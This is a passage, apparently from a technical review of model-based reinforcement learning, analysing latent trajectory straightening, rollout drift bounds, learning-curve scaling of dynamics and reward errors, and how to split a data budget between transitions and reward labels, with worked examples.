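where κ(B) is the corresponding ratio for the effect of the actions. For H = 5, reducing ε from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the second factor from about 141 to 5.

In a U-shaped maze, the straightening loss raised the success rate of open-loop planning from 44% to 94% for a model built on a pretrained image encoder. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the same type of model improved from 70% to 77%, but one with an encoder trained from scratch stayed at about 71%. When the goal was 50 steps away instead of at most 25, open-loop success on PushT never exceeded 20%. Some attempts failed because the imagined rollouts drifted from the real dynamics, which straightening does not prevent.

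Proposition 1 in *On Training in Imagination* connects the curvature loss to a Lipschitz constant. Define the latent velocity v(z) = f(z) − z, and suppose v has a Lipschitz constant ε between 0 and 1 on the states that the rollout visits. (This ε measures smoothness and is not a model error.) Write u = v(z_t) and w = v(z_{t+1}) for two consecutive steps, neither of them zero. Since z_{t+1} − z_t = u,

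‖w − u‖ ≤ ε‖u‖, and therefore ‖w‖ ≥ (1 − ε)‖u‖.

Expanding the square gives

‖w − u‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖w‖)² + 2‖u‖‖w‖(1 − cos θ).

Dropping the first term on the right, which cannot be negative, and inserting the two inequalities yields

1 − cos θ ≤ ‖w − u‖²/(2‖u‖‖w‖) ≤ ε²/(2(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.1, the curvature loss is at most 0.0056, which corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees per step. For ε = 0.5, the bound allows a turn of 41 degrees, but the first inequality alone limits it to 30 degrees.

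The proposition links two training objectives in one direction only. A slowly varying velocity implies a straight trajectory, but errors can grow rapidly even when the trajectory is straight. For example, if z′ = 2z, every trajectory follows a straight line and the curvature loss is zero, yet displacements double at each step.

A small ε can loosen the bound in Corollary 1. If v has constant ε, the distance between two visited states after one step is at least 1 − ε times the distance before it, so for ε = 0.1 an error shrinks by at most 10% per step. The controller in the feedback example halves errors because its ε is 0.5. With γ = 0.95 and everything else equal, raising C from 0.5 to 1 increases the dynamics coefficient from 36 to 380.

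Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on imagined rollouts, so their planning experiments don't show which effect would dominate in imagination training. Even for planning, the benefit varies. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) added the straightening loss to another world model and tested it in four environments with five planners each. Success rose in 11 of the 20 combinations, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 2. The changes ranged from −8.7 to +24.0 percentage points, and many of the smaller ones were within the spread between runs.

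On PushT the latent trajectories were already fairly straight without the extra loss, which may explain why the loss helped little there. Fu and Ning propose a loss that matches the angles between latent steps to the angles between actions, which lets a trajectory turn when the actions change direction. Their loss improved 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm in which the same action can move the fingertip differently depending on the position of the joints.

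### Shorter rollouts and real trajectories

The drift bound d_t ≤ ε_dyn(1 + K + … + Kᵗ⁻¹), with K = L_f(1 + L_π), holds for any K. Only the infinite sum over time needs γK < 1 to stay finite, so a task that ends after a fixed number of steps always has a finite bound. Asadi and colleagues proved a similar inequality for fixed action sequences, also without a limit on K. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) also uses fixed-length episodes and assumes Lipschitz dynamics with no upper limit on the constant.

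A finite bound may still be too large to use. The table gives the largest possible drift as a multiple of the one-step error.

| Steps | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 113 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 6,650 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 50 | 1.3 billion |

With a one-step error of a tenth of a millimetre and K = 1.5, the bound is 1.3 millimetres after 5 steps and 66 centimetres after 20. After 50 steps it is about 130 kilometres, which is too large to be useful for a robot arm.

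This drift is a reason to keep rollouts short. MBPO starts each rollout from a state in the real data, so the drift starts again from zero. But a short rollout covers little of the return. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the first 5 steps account for only 4.9% of it. A value function has to estimate the other 95%, so an error in that estimate carries over almost fully into the return. The start states also come from earlier policies, which may not have visited the states that the current policy will reach.

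Fröhlich, Lefarov and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, keep long rollouts and correct them with recorded trajectories. They start from the inequality

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − error for the new policy − error for the current policy,

where each error is the return gap of that policy. For a rollout of H steps, the error for the current policy grows at most in proportion to the smallest of γ/(1 − γ)², H/(1 − γ) and H². Real data are available for exactly this policy, so Fröhlich and colleagues use them to remove its error.

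Let s_t and a_t be the recorded states and actions, and ŝ_t and â_t the imagined ones. The corrected rollout follows

ŝ_{t+1} = s_{t+1} + f̂(ŝ_t, â_t) − f̂(s_t, a_t).

The recording supplies the next state, and the model only predicts how that next state would change if the current state or action were different. If the rollout repeats the recorded actions from the recorded starting state, the two model terms cancel and the rollout reproduces the real trajectory, however poor the model is. In the feedback example, where the model is always 0.01 too high, the correction also removes the error for every other action.

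For a general model with error g = f̂ − f in a deterministic environment, the correction changes the new error at each step from g(ŝ_t, â_t) to g(ŝ_t, â_t) − g(s_t, a_t). This difference is small when the imagined trajectory stays near the recorded one and g changes slowly, but far from the recording it can reach 2ε_dyn, twice the uncorrected limit. In experiments with the physics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet, Fröhlich and colleagues found that the correction made existing model-based methods more data-efficient, especially on the harder PyBullet tasks.

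The correction cannot fix a model that smooths out a collision. Suppose the cup clears the shelf by a millimetre in the recorded trajectory, and the new policy carries it two millimetres lower. If the dynamics model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its predicted next velocity changes by at most 0.002 metres per second. The cup therefore passes over the edge at almost full speed in the corrected rollout, while the real cup hits the shelf.

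## How fast reward and dynamics models improve with data

The bounds on the return gap treat the two one-step errors as fixed numbers. In practice both errors fall as the training data grow, and they may fall at very different rates. A common description of such a learning curve is the power law

ε(N) = A·N⁻ᵅ,

where N is the number of training samples and A and α are positive constants. The scaling exponent α sets the rate. Ten times as much data divides the error by 10ᵅ, which is 10 for α = 1 but only about 1.26 for α = 0.1.

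In the glass-cup example, 25 times as many labels made the typical error 5 times smaller, an exponent of 0.5, and the squared error 25 times smaller, an exponent of 1. Interpreting an exponent therefore requires knowing whether it refers to the error or to its square.

### Fitting the curve

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line with slope −α:

log ε = log A − α log N.

If the squared error falls from 0.40 at 1,000 samples to 0.20 at 10,000, then α is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30. Any two points lie on a line, so a real fit needs more sample sizes, preferably spread over a factor of 100 or more.

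At each training-set size, many models are trained with different random seeds, because a single run can be lucky. The seed determines the training sample and the initial weights. All models are tested on the same data, which none of them trained on, and the line is fitted to the average errors at each size. The bootstrap can give a confidence interval by resampling the runs with replacement and refitting the line a thousand times.

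A learning curve can also level off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the law as L∞ + A·C⁻ᵅ, where C is the amount of data, computation or model size and L∞ is a floor that remains however large C gets. Only the excess over the floor forms a straight line on log axes, so fitting a plain power law to the whole curve gives too small an exponent. According to the text, slopes also differ between regimes, so a fitted law holds only locally.

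A stricter test is to predict a result that the fit did not use. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, ran this test on a model-free agent, one that learns without a dynamics model, in the games Starpilot and Craftax. They estimated the best network size for training budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and extrapolated to 10¹⁸. The predicted size was 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax. They left model-based agents to future work, so their laws contain no exponents for dynamics or reward error.

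### The teacher-student experiment

Timor and colleagues measured both exponents in an artificial environment. Two teacher neural networks with fixed random weights compute the true next state and reward, and student networks learn to imitate them from examples. A state consists of 12 numbers and an action of 4. Each teacher has 64 hidden units with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The dynamics teacher's outputs pass through tanh, which keeps every coordinate of the next state between −1 and 1. The reward is the other teacher's output divided by √64, with no tanh.

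The students have the same width and number of layers as the teachers, and the dynamics student and the reward student share no weights. Timor and colleagues trained them on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 samples, with 100 seeds at each size, and tested them on a fixed set of 5,000 transitions. They also trained students on 500,000 samples, but left that size out of the fit because it had only one seed.

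| | Dynamics | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted squared error | 0.34·N^(−0.11) | 90.4·N^(−0.96) |
| 95% interval for the exponent | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| R² of the line | 0.954 | 0.997 |
| Fitted error at 2,000 samples | 0.147 | 0.061 |
| Fitted error at 200,000 samples | 0.089 | 0.0007 |
| Data needed to halve the error | about 550 times as much | about 2.1 times as much |

A hundredfold increase in data cut the squared dynamics error by a factor of about 1.7 and the squared reward error by a factor of about 83. The exponent for reward error, 0.96, is nearly 9 times the exponent for dynamics error, 0.11.

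These are average squared errors, while Lemma 1 uses the largest unsquared errors. Timor and colleagues describe the averages as practical surrogates. Taking square roots halves both exponents, to about 0.055 and 0.48, and leaves their ratio unchanged. With the halved exponents, a hundred times as much data divides the typical dynamics error by about 1.3 and the typical reward error by about 9. The largest errors may shrink much more slowly than the average, especially if a few states lie near an edge like that of the shelf.

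The narrow intervals measure only the variation across the 100 student seeds. The teachers' weights come from one fixed seed, so the intervals don't measure how much the exponents would change in another environment.

### Why the dynamics curve is so flat

Timor and colleagues say the ninefold ratio is consistent with a reward being one number and a state being twelve, and that its exact value depends on the dimensions and architectures. But the number of outputs does not by itself change an exponent. If twelve separate students each predicted one coordinate with a squared error of C·N^(−0.96), their total error would be 12C·N^(−0.96), which is twelve times as large at every N but has the same slope on log axes.

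The tanh is a better explanation. Timor and colleagues do not report how large the dynamics teacher's outputs are before the tanh, but their appendix gives enough detail to estimate this. They draw all teacher weights from a normal distribution with variance 1. Suppose the state coordinates are close to ±1, which the result will confirm, and the actions lie between −1 and 1. The squares of the 16 inputs then add up to between 12 and 16, which is also the variance of each hidden unit's input. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square to between 6 and 8. Each output before the tanh is a sum of 64 such units with random weights, so its variance is between 384 and 512 and its standard deviation is about 20 to 23.

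The teacher's outputs have a standard deviation of 20, so about 88% of them lie beyond ±3. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, the same share of next-state coordinates are within 0.005 of +1 or −1. The dynamics student therefore mostly has to learn whether the teacher's output is positive or negative. Where the output changes sign, the coordinate jumps between nearly −1 and nearly +1 within a narrow range of inputs, much as a cup's velocity differs sharply depending on whether it just clears the shelf or just hits it.

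The dynamics student has no tanh at its output. With one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, it could exactly reproduce the teacher's output before the tanh, but it can only approximate the sharp steps that the tanh produces. More data cannot remove the resulting error. The reward student does not have this limitation, because some setting of its weights matches the reward teacher exactly.

Such an error would appear as a floor in the learning curve. In the curve 0.08 + 3/√N, for example, the excess error falls with an exponent of 0.5 towards a floor of 0.08. A plain power law fitted to this curve at the same seven sizes gives 0.32·N^(−0.11) with an R² of 0.94, close to the published fit of 0.34·N^(−0.11) with an R² of 0.954. It is therefore hard to tell from the reported numbers whether the error follows a slow power law or a faster one that levels off, though this does not prove that there is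 a floor. At 2 million samples, the published law gives an error of 0.069, while the curve with a floor gives 0.082 and is almost at its floor. At 500,000 samples the two predictions are 0.080 and 0.084, so even the unused run would have been a weak test.

Across 30 linear-quadratic problems that Timor and colleagues use to test their budget formula, dynamics and reward errors fall at nearly the same rate as data increases. The fitted exponents range from 0.97 to 1.05 for dynamics and from 0.99 to 1.08 for reward, and every fit has an R² of at least 0.995. The linear dynamics in these problems have no saturating output. An exponent of 1 is the textbook rate at which squared error falls when a model of the right form has a fixed number of parameters to estimate. The similar exponents suggest that the gap in the teacher-student experiment comes from its particular functions and students.

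Every student trained for 200 passes through its data in batches of 256, so the largest dataset came with about 100 times as many weight updates as the smallest. Timor and colleagues report that the training error had levelled off at every size, which makes this difference less worrying, but they did not vary dataset size and the number of updates separately.

Three small changes would help to separate the explanations for the flat curve. Training a dynamics student on a single coordinate of the next state should make the curve much steeper if the number of outputs is the cause. If saturation is the cause, giving the student a tanh or scaling down the teacher's weights so that its outputs rarely saturate should have that effect.

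The ninefold ratio is fairly precise, but it comes from one pair of students in one saturated environment, so it is a poor default for other systems. A project that uses exponents to set its budget, as a later section does, should fit them on its own data.

### Counting what each model has to learn

A more general reason to expect dynamics to need more data than rewards is that they have more unknowns. In a problem with S states and A actions, a complete reward table has S·A entries. A table of transition probabilities also needs an entry for each possible next state, so it has S²·A. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 rewards and 10 million probabilities.

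If each state and action is observed n times, the error in an average reward falls as 1/√n. For the estimated probabilities, the absolute errors over all S next states typically add up to at most √(S/n). Here this is up to about 32 times as large as 1/√n, so reaching a given accuracy can take up to 1,000 times as many observations. Because both errors fall as 1/√n, they form parallel lines on log axes, and the number of next states explains a difference in A but not in α.

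The advantage of reward also shrinks when each state and action can lead to only a few next states. In a deterministic environment, reward has no advantage by this count, because the transition table has only one next state for each state and action. The teacher-student environment is deterministic, so the tabular argument does not explain its flat dynamics curve.

The number of table entries is only a rough guide for neural networks, because they don't learn each entry separately. It also doesn't account for how easy each entry is to observe or how often an informative example appears. Rewards can be much harder to observe than dynamics, and informative examples of them can be much rarer.

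### Labels, preferences and hidden rewards

The robot arm's rater needs almost 17 hours to produce 2,000 labels, the size of the smallest dataset in the teacher-student experiment. In that time, the arm records 1.2 million transitions. Even if reward error falls faster per sample than dynamics error, the reward model may remain much less accurate because it has so few samples. The experiment also used exact rewards, and a later section considers how noisy labels affect the learning curve.

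Learning rewards from preferences makes each label less informative. When a person watches two attempts and says which was better, the reward model gets one label for the whole pair, and that label doesn't show which steps or features of the scene the choice depended on. The same two videos give the dynamics model a training target at every step, because each step has a recorded next state.

Some rewards depend on details that the image does not show. Suppose the gripper hides the edge of the shelf, and placements that look identical deserve 4 points half of the time and 6 points the other half. The best prediction from the image is 5, with a squared error of 1. More images from the same camera cannot lower this error, so it is a floor in the reward curve. A second camera could lower the floor, as could a model that remembers earlier frames in which the edge was visible.

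### Sparse rewards and DreamSmooth

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) showed that a reward model can fail badly when rewards are rare or their timing is ambiguous. One task gives a large reward when a block first touches a bin, a moment the camera cannot clearly see. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, Dreamer 3's reward model missed most of the rewards. In RoboDesk, where a simulated arm must complete three tasks in order, the model did not reliably detect when the second task was complete, and the policy got stuck after the first.

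Lee and colleagues suspect that the squared-error loss leads models to miss sparse rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at one step and all other rewards are zero. A model that predicts the reward one step late is wrong by 1 at two steps, for a total squared error of 2, whereas a model that always predicts zero has an error of only 1.

This can only be part of the explanation. If the model can narrow a reward of 1 down to five equally likely steps, it minimizes squared error by predicting 0.2 at each of them. The error is then 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting zero throughout, and the predicted total is still correct. Predicting zero would minimize absolute error in this case, but a loss based on absolute error performed much worse in RoboDesk. The rarity of sparse rewards also plays a part. When Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those with a sparse reward, the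 policy learned faster, though still more slowly than with their own method. Larger reward networks made almost no difference, so limited capacity was probably not the cause.

Their method replaces each reward in the training data with a weighted average over neighbouring steps, so the model is penalised only slightly for predicting a reward a few steps early or late. The weights add up to 1, which preserves the total reward. The change takes one line of code. Dreamer 3 with this change learned RoboDesk, an earthmoving task and a block-turning task for a robot hand faster and better, with three seeds per task. It made little difference on standard benchmarks with easily predicted rewards.

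Smoothing can only spread out a reward that the agent has already found. *SLOPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method for sparse rewards, reimplemented DreamSmooth with a wider average. It reports that this version failed on pick-out-of-hole, a hard task where the agent rarely gets any signal.

### Reward and image losses in one network

Unlike the students in the teacher-student experiment, which share no weights, the Dreamer systems predict images and rewards from a common internal state. How well they learn the reward therefore depends on how heavily the reward loss is weighted, as well as on the number of labels. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 values, while the reward is a single number, so image errors can dominate training.

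In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured this imbalance in Dreamer 2 on simulated robot tasks. The reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss, and raising its weight from 1 to 10 or 100 made the policy learn considerably faster. In a test on a fixed set of recordings, the default model wrongly predicted that a lever would rise with the robot's arm and gave a reward for it. With the same data but a weight of 100, the model correctly predicted that the lever would stay down.

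Training on rewards without images worked poorly and gave erratic results, which is consistent with Dreamer 3's reliance on reconstructing its observations. A single reward value per step seems to give the model too little information to learn a useful internal state.

HarmonyDream adjusts the loss weights automatically. In its simplest form, it replaces each loss L with L/σ + log σ and learns σ along with the network. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ = L on average, so each weighted loss L/σ is about 1. This would give a very small reward loss an extreme weight, so Ma and colleagues use log(1 + σ) instead of log σ. A reward loss of 0.01 then gets a weight of about 9.5 rather than 100.

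*HarmonyDream* raised success rates or returns on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points compared with Dreamer 2. Its success rate exceeded 75% on a pushing task and 90% on an assembly task that Dreamer 2 had failed to learn. Gains were marginal on Crafter and standard control tasks, where the important objects are large and the background is plain. The results therefore support raising the reward weight when images are cluttered and the important objects are small, but not on every task.

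*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) later used the same loss balancing in a multi-task system. But *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found no significant difference between training a reproduction of Dreamer 4 for 30,000 further steps with a reward loss and without one. That comparison started from a pretrained model, so it does not contradict the finding that the balance matters when learning from scratch.

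### From better predictions to better policies

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In Crafter, smoothing improved reward detection for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached. But when the smoothing average included future steps, the policy did worse than unmodified Dreamer 3.

One reason may be that Lee and colleagues counted a prediction as a detection if it exceeded half the target reward at the correct step. For a reward of 1, that threshold is 0.5 without smoothing but only about 0.07 with the Gaussian average they used, because the smoothed reward peaks at about 0.13. The count also excludes false alarms, in which the model predicts a reward that never comes.

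The paper attributes the poor results to false alarms. A model trained on averages that include future steps has to predict rewards before they arrive, and sometimes it predicts one that does not arrive. The paper tests this explanation with three versions of the average. Using only past steps gave the best policy, the symmetric average came second, and using only future steps was worst. A learning curve for average reward error would not distinguish false alarms from missed rewards, but the difference matters because a policy can learn to seek out falsely predicted rewards.

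Returns also follow less regular curves than prediction errors. Zheng and colleagues found that their scaling law fitted the average return in Craftax poorly and had a large error when extrapolated. A rating based on which of two agents earned the higher return on the same game level was much more predictable. Even so, at 100 times the largest budget in the original fitting range, the law overestimated the win rate by about 11 percentage points in both games.

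In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one with a budget of 10¹⁴ operations, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again with 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this switch between skills favoured the smaller network, which saw more data for the same computation. As model error falls smoothly, the agent's return may therefore rise suddenly, or not rise for a while.

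## Splitting a budget between transitions and reward labels

Buying transitions lowers the dynamics error, and buying labels lowers the reward error. Choosing between them takes more than the learning curves, because the two errors affect the return by different amounts and the two kinds of data have different prices. Theorem 1 of Timor and colleagues combines the learning curves with the prices and the coefficients of Lemma 1.

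Suppose a project buys N_dyn transitions at a price of c_dyn each and N_rew labels at c_rew each, so its budget is

B = c_dyn·N_dyn + c_rew·N_rew.

The errors follow power laws, ε_dyn = A_dyn·N_dyn⁻ᵅ and ε_rew = A_rew·N_rew⁻ᵝ. Both terms of Lemma 1 contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which changes the size of the bound but not the split that minimises it. Without that factor, the quantity to minimise is

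ε_rew + W·ε_dyn, with W = γL_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)).

W is the weight of a unit of dynamics error relative to a unit of reward error. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, W is about 4.15.

### The condition for the best split

At the best split, one more dollar lowers the bound by the same amount whether it buys transitions or labels. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one to the other would help. To find this point, add the budget constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ,

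W·A_dyn·N_dyn⁻ᵅ + A_rew·N_rew⁻ᵝ + λ(c_dyn·N_dyn + c_rew·N_rew − B),

and set the derivatives with respect to N_dyn and N_rew to zero:

αWε_dyn/N_dyn = λc_dyn and βε_rew/N_rew = λc_rew.

Multiplying each equation by its sample count and dividing one by the other gives

c_dyn·N_dyn/(c_rew·N_rew) = αWε_dyn/(βε_rew).

The left side is the money spent on transitions divided by the money spent on labels. A project should therefore spend on each type of data in proportion to its exponent times its share of the remaining error bound. Both power laws are convex, so only one split satisfies the condition, and it is the minimum. Theorem 1 states the same result as a ratio of sample counts:

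N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) · W · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew).

The errors on the right side of the formula are those at the best split, and they depend on the sample counts on the left, so the formula does not give the ratio directly. With a project's current errors and spending, the spending condition shows only which way to shift the budget. If its left side is smaller than its right, the next dollar should go to transitions.

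### How labels grow with transitions

Replacing the errors with their power laws removes the circularity:

N_rew¹⁺ᵝ = (βA_rew·c_dyn)/(αW·A_dyn·c_rew) · N_dyn¹⁺ᵅ.

The best number of labels therefore grows as N_dyn to the power (1 + α)/(1 + β). Prices and Lipschitz constants affect how many labels are needed for a given number of transitions, but not how fast that number grows.

With the published exponents from the teacher-student experiment, α = 0.11 and β = 0.96, the power is 1.11/1.96, or about 0.57, so ten times as many transitions require 3.7 times as many labels. Lemma 1 requires unsquared error, which halves both exponents, a correction Timor and colleagues do not make. The power is then 1.055/1.48, or about 0.71, and the same increase in transitions requires 5.2 times as many labels.

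In both cases the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of transitions, so the labels' share of the budget falls as the budget grows. If the two exponents are equal, as they nearly are in the linear-quadratic problems, the power is 1 and the shares stay fixed.

### A worked allocation

Suppose the budget is $7,200, and an hour of robot time and an hour of a rater's time each cost $72. Given the earlier figures for transitions and labels per hour, a transition costs 0.1 cents and a label costs 60 cents.

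The learning curves are the square roots of the published fits, ε_dyn = 0.583·N_dyn^(−0.055) and ε_rew = 9.51·N_rew^(−0.48), and W is 4.15 as above. These curves and Lipschitz constants come from different systems, and the fits stop at 200,000 samples, so the results illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for a real arm.

The growth rule and the budget now give two equations:

N_rew^1.48 = 0.0571·N_dyn^1.055 and N_dyn + 600·N_rew = 7,200,000.

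Trial and error solves them quickly. With 3 million transitions, the rule gives about 5,980 labels, for a total cost of $6,590. With 4 million, it gives about 7,350 labels, for a total of $8,410. The solution is about 3.33 million transitions for $3,330 and 6,450 labels for $3,870.

At this split, W·ε_dyn is 1.06 and ε_rew is 0.14. Dynamics error accounts for 88% of the bound, but transitions get only 46% of the budget because adding more of them reduces that error slowly. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

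| | Transitions | Labels | Share of money spent on labels | Bound on the return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.33 million | 6,450 | 54% | 12.0 |
| Label costs $2.40 | 2.40 million | 2,000 | 67% | 13.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | 3.80 million | 5,670 | 47% | 161 |
| L_f = 0.7 | 5.53 million | 2,790 | 23% | 63 |
| Budget of $72,000 | 46.6 million | 42,300 | 35% | 9.7 |

When the price of a label quadruples, the project buys fewer than a third as many labels but spends more on them in total. Timor and colleagues note that cheaper labels shift the allocation towards labels. That is true of the number of samples, but the amount spent on labels falls as they get cheaper.

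Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 13 times as large but barely changes the split, because most of the increase comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies both errors. The split depends much more on the smoothness of the dynamics. Raising L_f to 0.7 brings γL_f(1 + L_π) close to 1, and the share of the budget spent on labels falls to 23%.

The minimum is also shallow, so a rough split is good enough in the original example. Spending 20% of the budget on transitions instead of 46% would raise the bound by about 2%, and spending 80% would raise it by about 5%.

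This helps because the dynamics error may level off, as in the earlier curve 0.08 + 3/√N. Replacing the power law with the square root of that curve gives a best split of about 1.13 million transitions and 10,100 labels, with 84% of the money spent on labels. If the error does level off, using the power-law split would put the bound only about 1% above its minimum.

### Testing the formula

The split is more sensitive to W, which depends on worst-case Lipschitz constants. Timor and colleagues tested the formula with these constants on 30 linear-quadratic problems. It overestimated the best ratio of transitions to labels on all 30, by a median factor of about 1,968.

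An error of this size would matter even with a shallow minimum. If the true W in the worked example were 2,000 times smaller, the best split would be about 5,900 transitions and 12,000 labels. A project that used W = 4.15 would spend $3,330 on transitions instead of about $6, and its weighted error would be a third larger than necessary.

The source of the factor is unclear. The published constants put W between about 0.8 and 1.5 in these problems, so W is not large. The return must therefore be far less sensitive to dynamics errors than W allows. One possible reason is that a quadratic reward is flat at its peak, while L_r measures its steepest slope in the allowed region. A policy that stays near the peak would lose little reward from a small displacement.

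Two details in the paper make the test harder to interpret. First, the printed formula for the discrepancy omits W and the prices, although the reported results make sense only as a comparison of predicted and realised ratios. Second, Timor and colleagues report that replacing L_f with a measured sensitivity in the expression 1 − γL_f(1 + L_π) reduces the dynamics coefficient by a median factor of 2.37. In these problems the expression is at least 0.772 and can rise to at most 1, so the coefficient could fall by a factor of at most 1.30, and at least one of the printed definition and the reported number is wrong.

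The formula did much better with measured sensitivities in place of global constants. To measure the sensitivity to dynamics error, Timor and colleagues start from the true dynamics f and move a small fraction h of the way towards the learned dynamics f̂. They then recompute the policy's return and divide its change by the size of the step:

S_f = |return with f + h(f̂ − f) − return with f| / (h‖f̂ − f‖).

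S_r is the same quantity for the reward. Both measure how much the return changes in the direction of the model's actual error, while a Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the worst direction at the worst point.

On 18 test cases with a tanh or sine return, the median absolute log residual was 0.054, a difference of about 5.5% between the predicted and realised ratios. On nine cases with a quadratic return, the median residual was 0.074 with the measured sensitivity and 0.684 with a worst-case sensitivity twice as large. The 0.684 is close to log 2 (0.693), so doubling the sensitivity roughly doubled the predicted ratio. The formula matched exactly on 30 linear cases, where the algebra guarantees agreement.

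These results support the reasoning behind the formula but offer little help in applying it. Computing S_f requires the true dynamics, which are unknown when a project has to learn a dynamics model. Even in a simulator, each measurement requires evaluating the policy again with altered dynamics, and the result changes as the policy and the models change. Timor and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical at scale.

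### When labels are comparisons

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) had already separated the two sources of error for labels that compare trajectories. It studies a setting in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can ask a person which of two trajectories is better. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two returns.

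Their method trains the policy pessimistically, lowering its predicted return where the models are uncertain. With N_o recorded transitions and N_p comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

a/√N_o + b/√N_p.

The constant a is larger when the recordings poorly cover what the best policy would do. The constant b depends on how large returns can get, because a comparison between trajectories with very different returns almost always has the same outcome and so gives little information about the size of the difference. The factor in b that accounts for this is about 5 if returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5.

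Both exponents are ½, so the growth rule gives a fixed ratio of transitions to comparisons. Applying the Lagrange condition to this bound yields

N_o/N_p = (a·c_pref/(b·c_dyn))^(2/3),

where c_pref is the price of a comparison. If a and b are equal and a comparison costs as much as 600 transitions, the best ratio is about 71 transitions per comparison, with 89% of the money going to comparisons. Pace and colleagues do not make this calculation, since they take the recordings as given.

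The number of comparisons needed to reach a target loss ε grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε_T is the transition term. For a target of 20 points, improving the dynamics model so that ε_T falls from 15 to 10 cuts the required comparisons to a quarter. If ε_T exceeds 20, no number of comparisons can guarantee the target. In a small test problem called Star MDP, the number of comparisons needed did fall as the set of recordings grew.

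The choice of trajectories to compare also affects how many labels are needed. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Pace and colleagues needed about 642 comparisons of recorded trajectories to come within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale, even when they selected the pairs with the most uncertain outcome. They needed about 225 when they compared imagined rollouts from policies that might be optimal. That saved more labels than most changes to the split in the worked example would.

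Theorem 1 and this bound assume that the reward term depends only on the labels, which is false when the reward model's inputs come from the dynamics model. For instance, if the gripper hides the cup, a system may have to infer the cup's position from earlier frames and predicted motion. If the inferred position is wrong, the system pairs the rater's label with the wrong state.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this case. The learner maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far, and fits the reward to comparisons of belief trajectories. The bound on the error in the reward parameters has a sampling term that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and other terms that depend on the average belief error ε_b and shrink roughly as √ε_b.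 More comparisons do not directly reduce the belief-error terms. Once N is of order 1/ε_b, the sampling term is no larger than they are, and improving the dynamics model becomes more useful than collecting more comparisons.

In a synthetic test, Zolnouri and Cayci fixed the average belief error at levels from 0.05 to 0.30 and varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000. The reward error fell with more comparisons and was generally higher when the beliefs were worse. They imposed the belief errors directly and did not train a dynamics model or a policy, so the test does not show how many transitions a given improvement would require.

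For systems of this kind, Theorem 1 understates the value of transitions because it leaves out their effect on the reward model. The same may apply to the Dreamer systems, whose reward predictors use a learned internal state.

### Deciding with pilot purchases

A project could avoid estimating W by measuring the value of each kind of data directly. It would spend a small sum, say $500, on extra transitions and the same amount on extra labels. It would train one policy with only the extra transitions and another with only the extra labels, then run both on the real arm. It would spend the next part of the budget on the data type that produced the higher real return, and repeat the comparison as its dataset grew. This is a suggestion that Timor and colleagues did not test.

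A cheaper version removes data instead of buying more. The project trains one policy without the last $500 worth of transitions and another without the last $500 worth of labels. It then buys more of the data type whose removal lowered the real return more.

Both versions need a reliable measurement of the return. If scores for individual placements have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a half-point difference between policies at two standard errors takes 128 placements per policy. Scoring all 256 placements at 60 cents a label costs about $154. The project should repeat the comparison with several training seeds. The imagined return cannot replace these tests because it contains the model errors that the purchase is meant to reduce.

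If the two policies perform about equally well, the split probably matters little at that point. But returns can rise suddenly when a policy acquires a new skill, as they did in Craftax, so a small pilot can miss the benefit of adding more data than the pilot did.

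## What noise and bias do to the policy gradient

The budget formula accounts only for the size of a reward error. The policy update also depends on whether the error is noise or bias, because REINFORCE averages over many rollouts, which shrinks noise but not bias.

### REINFORCE with two actions

Suppose the robot arm chooses between a metal cup, which earns 1.0 point, and a glass cup, which earns 0.9. This is a bandit, a problem with one decision and no later states. The policy has one adjustable number θ and picks the metal cup with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected reward is 0.9 + 0.1p, so the derivative with respect to θ is 0.1p(1 − p), or 0.025 at p = 0.5.

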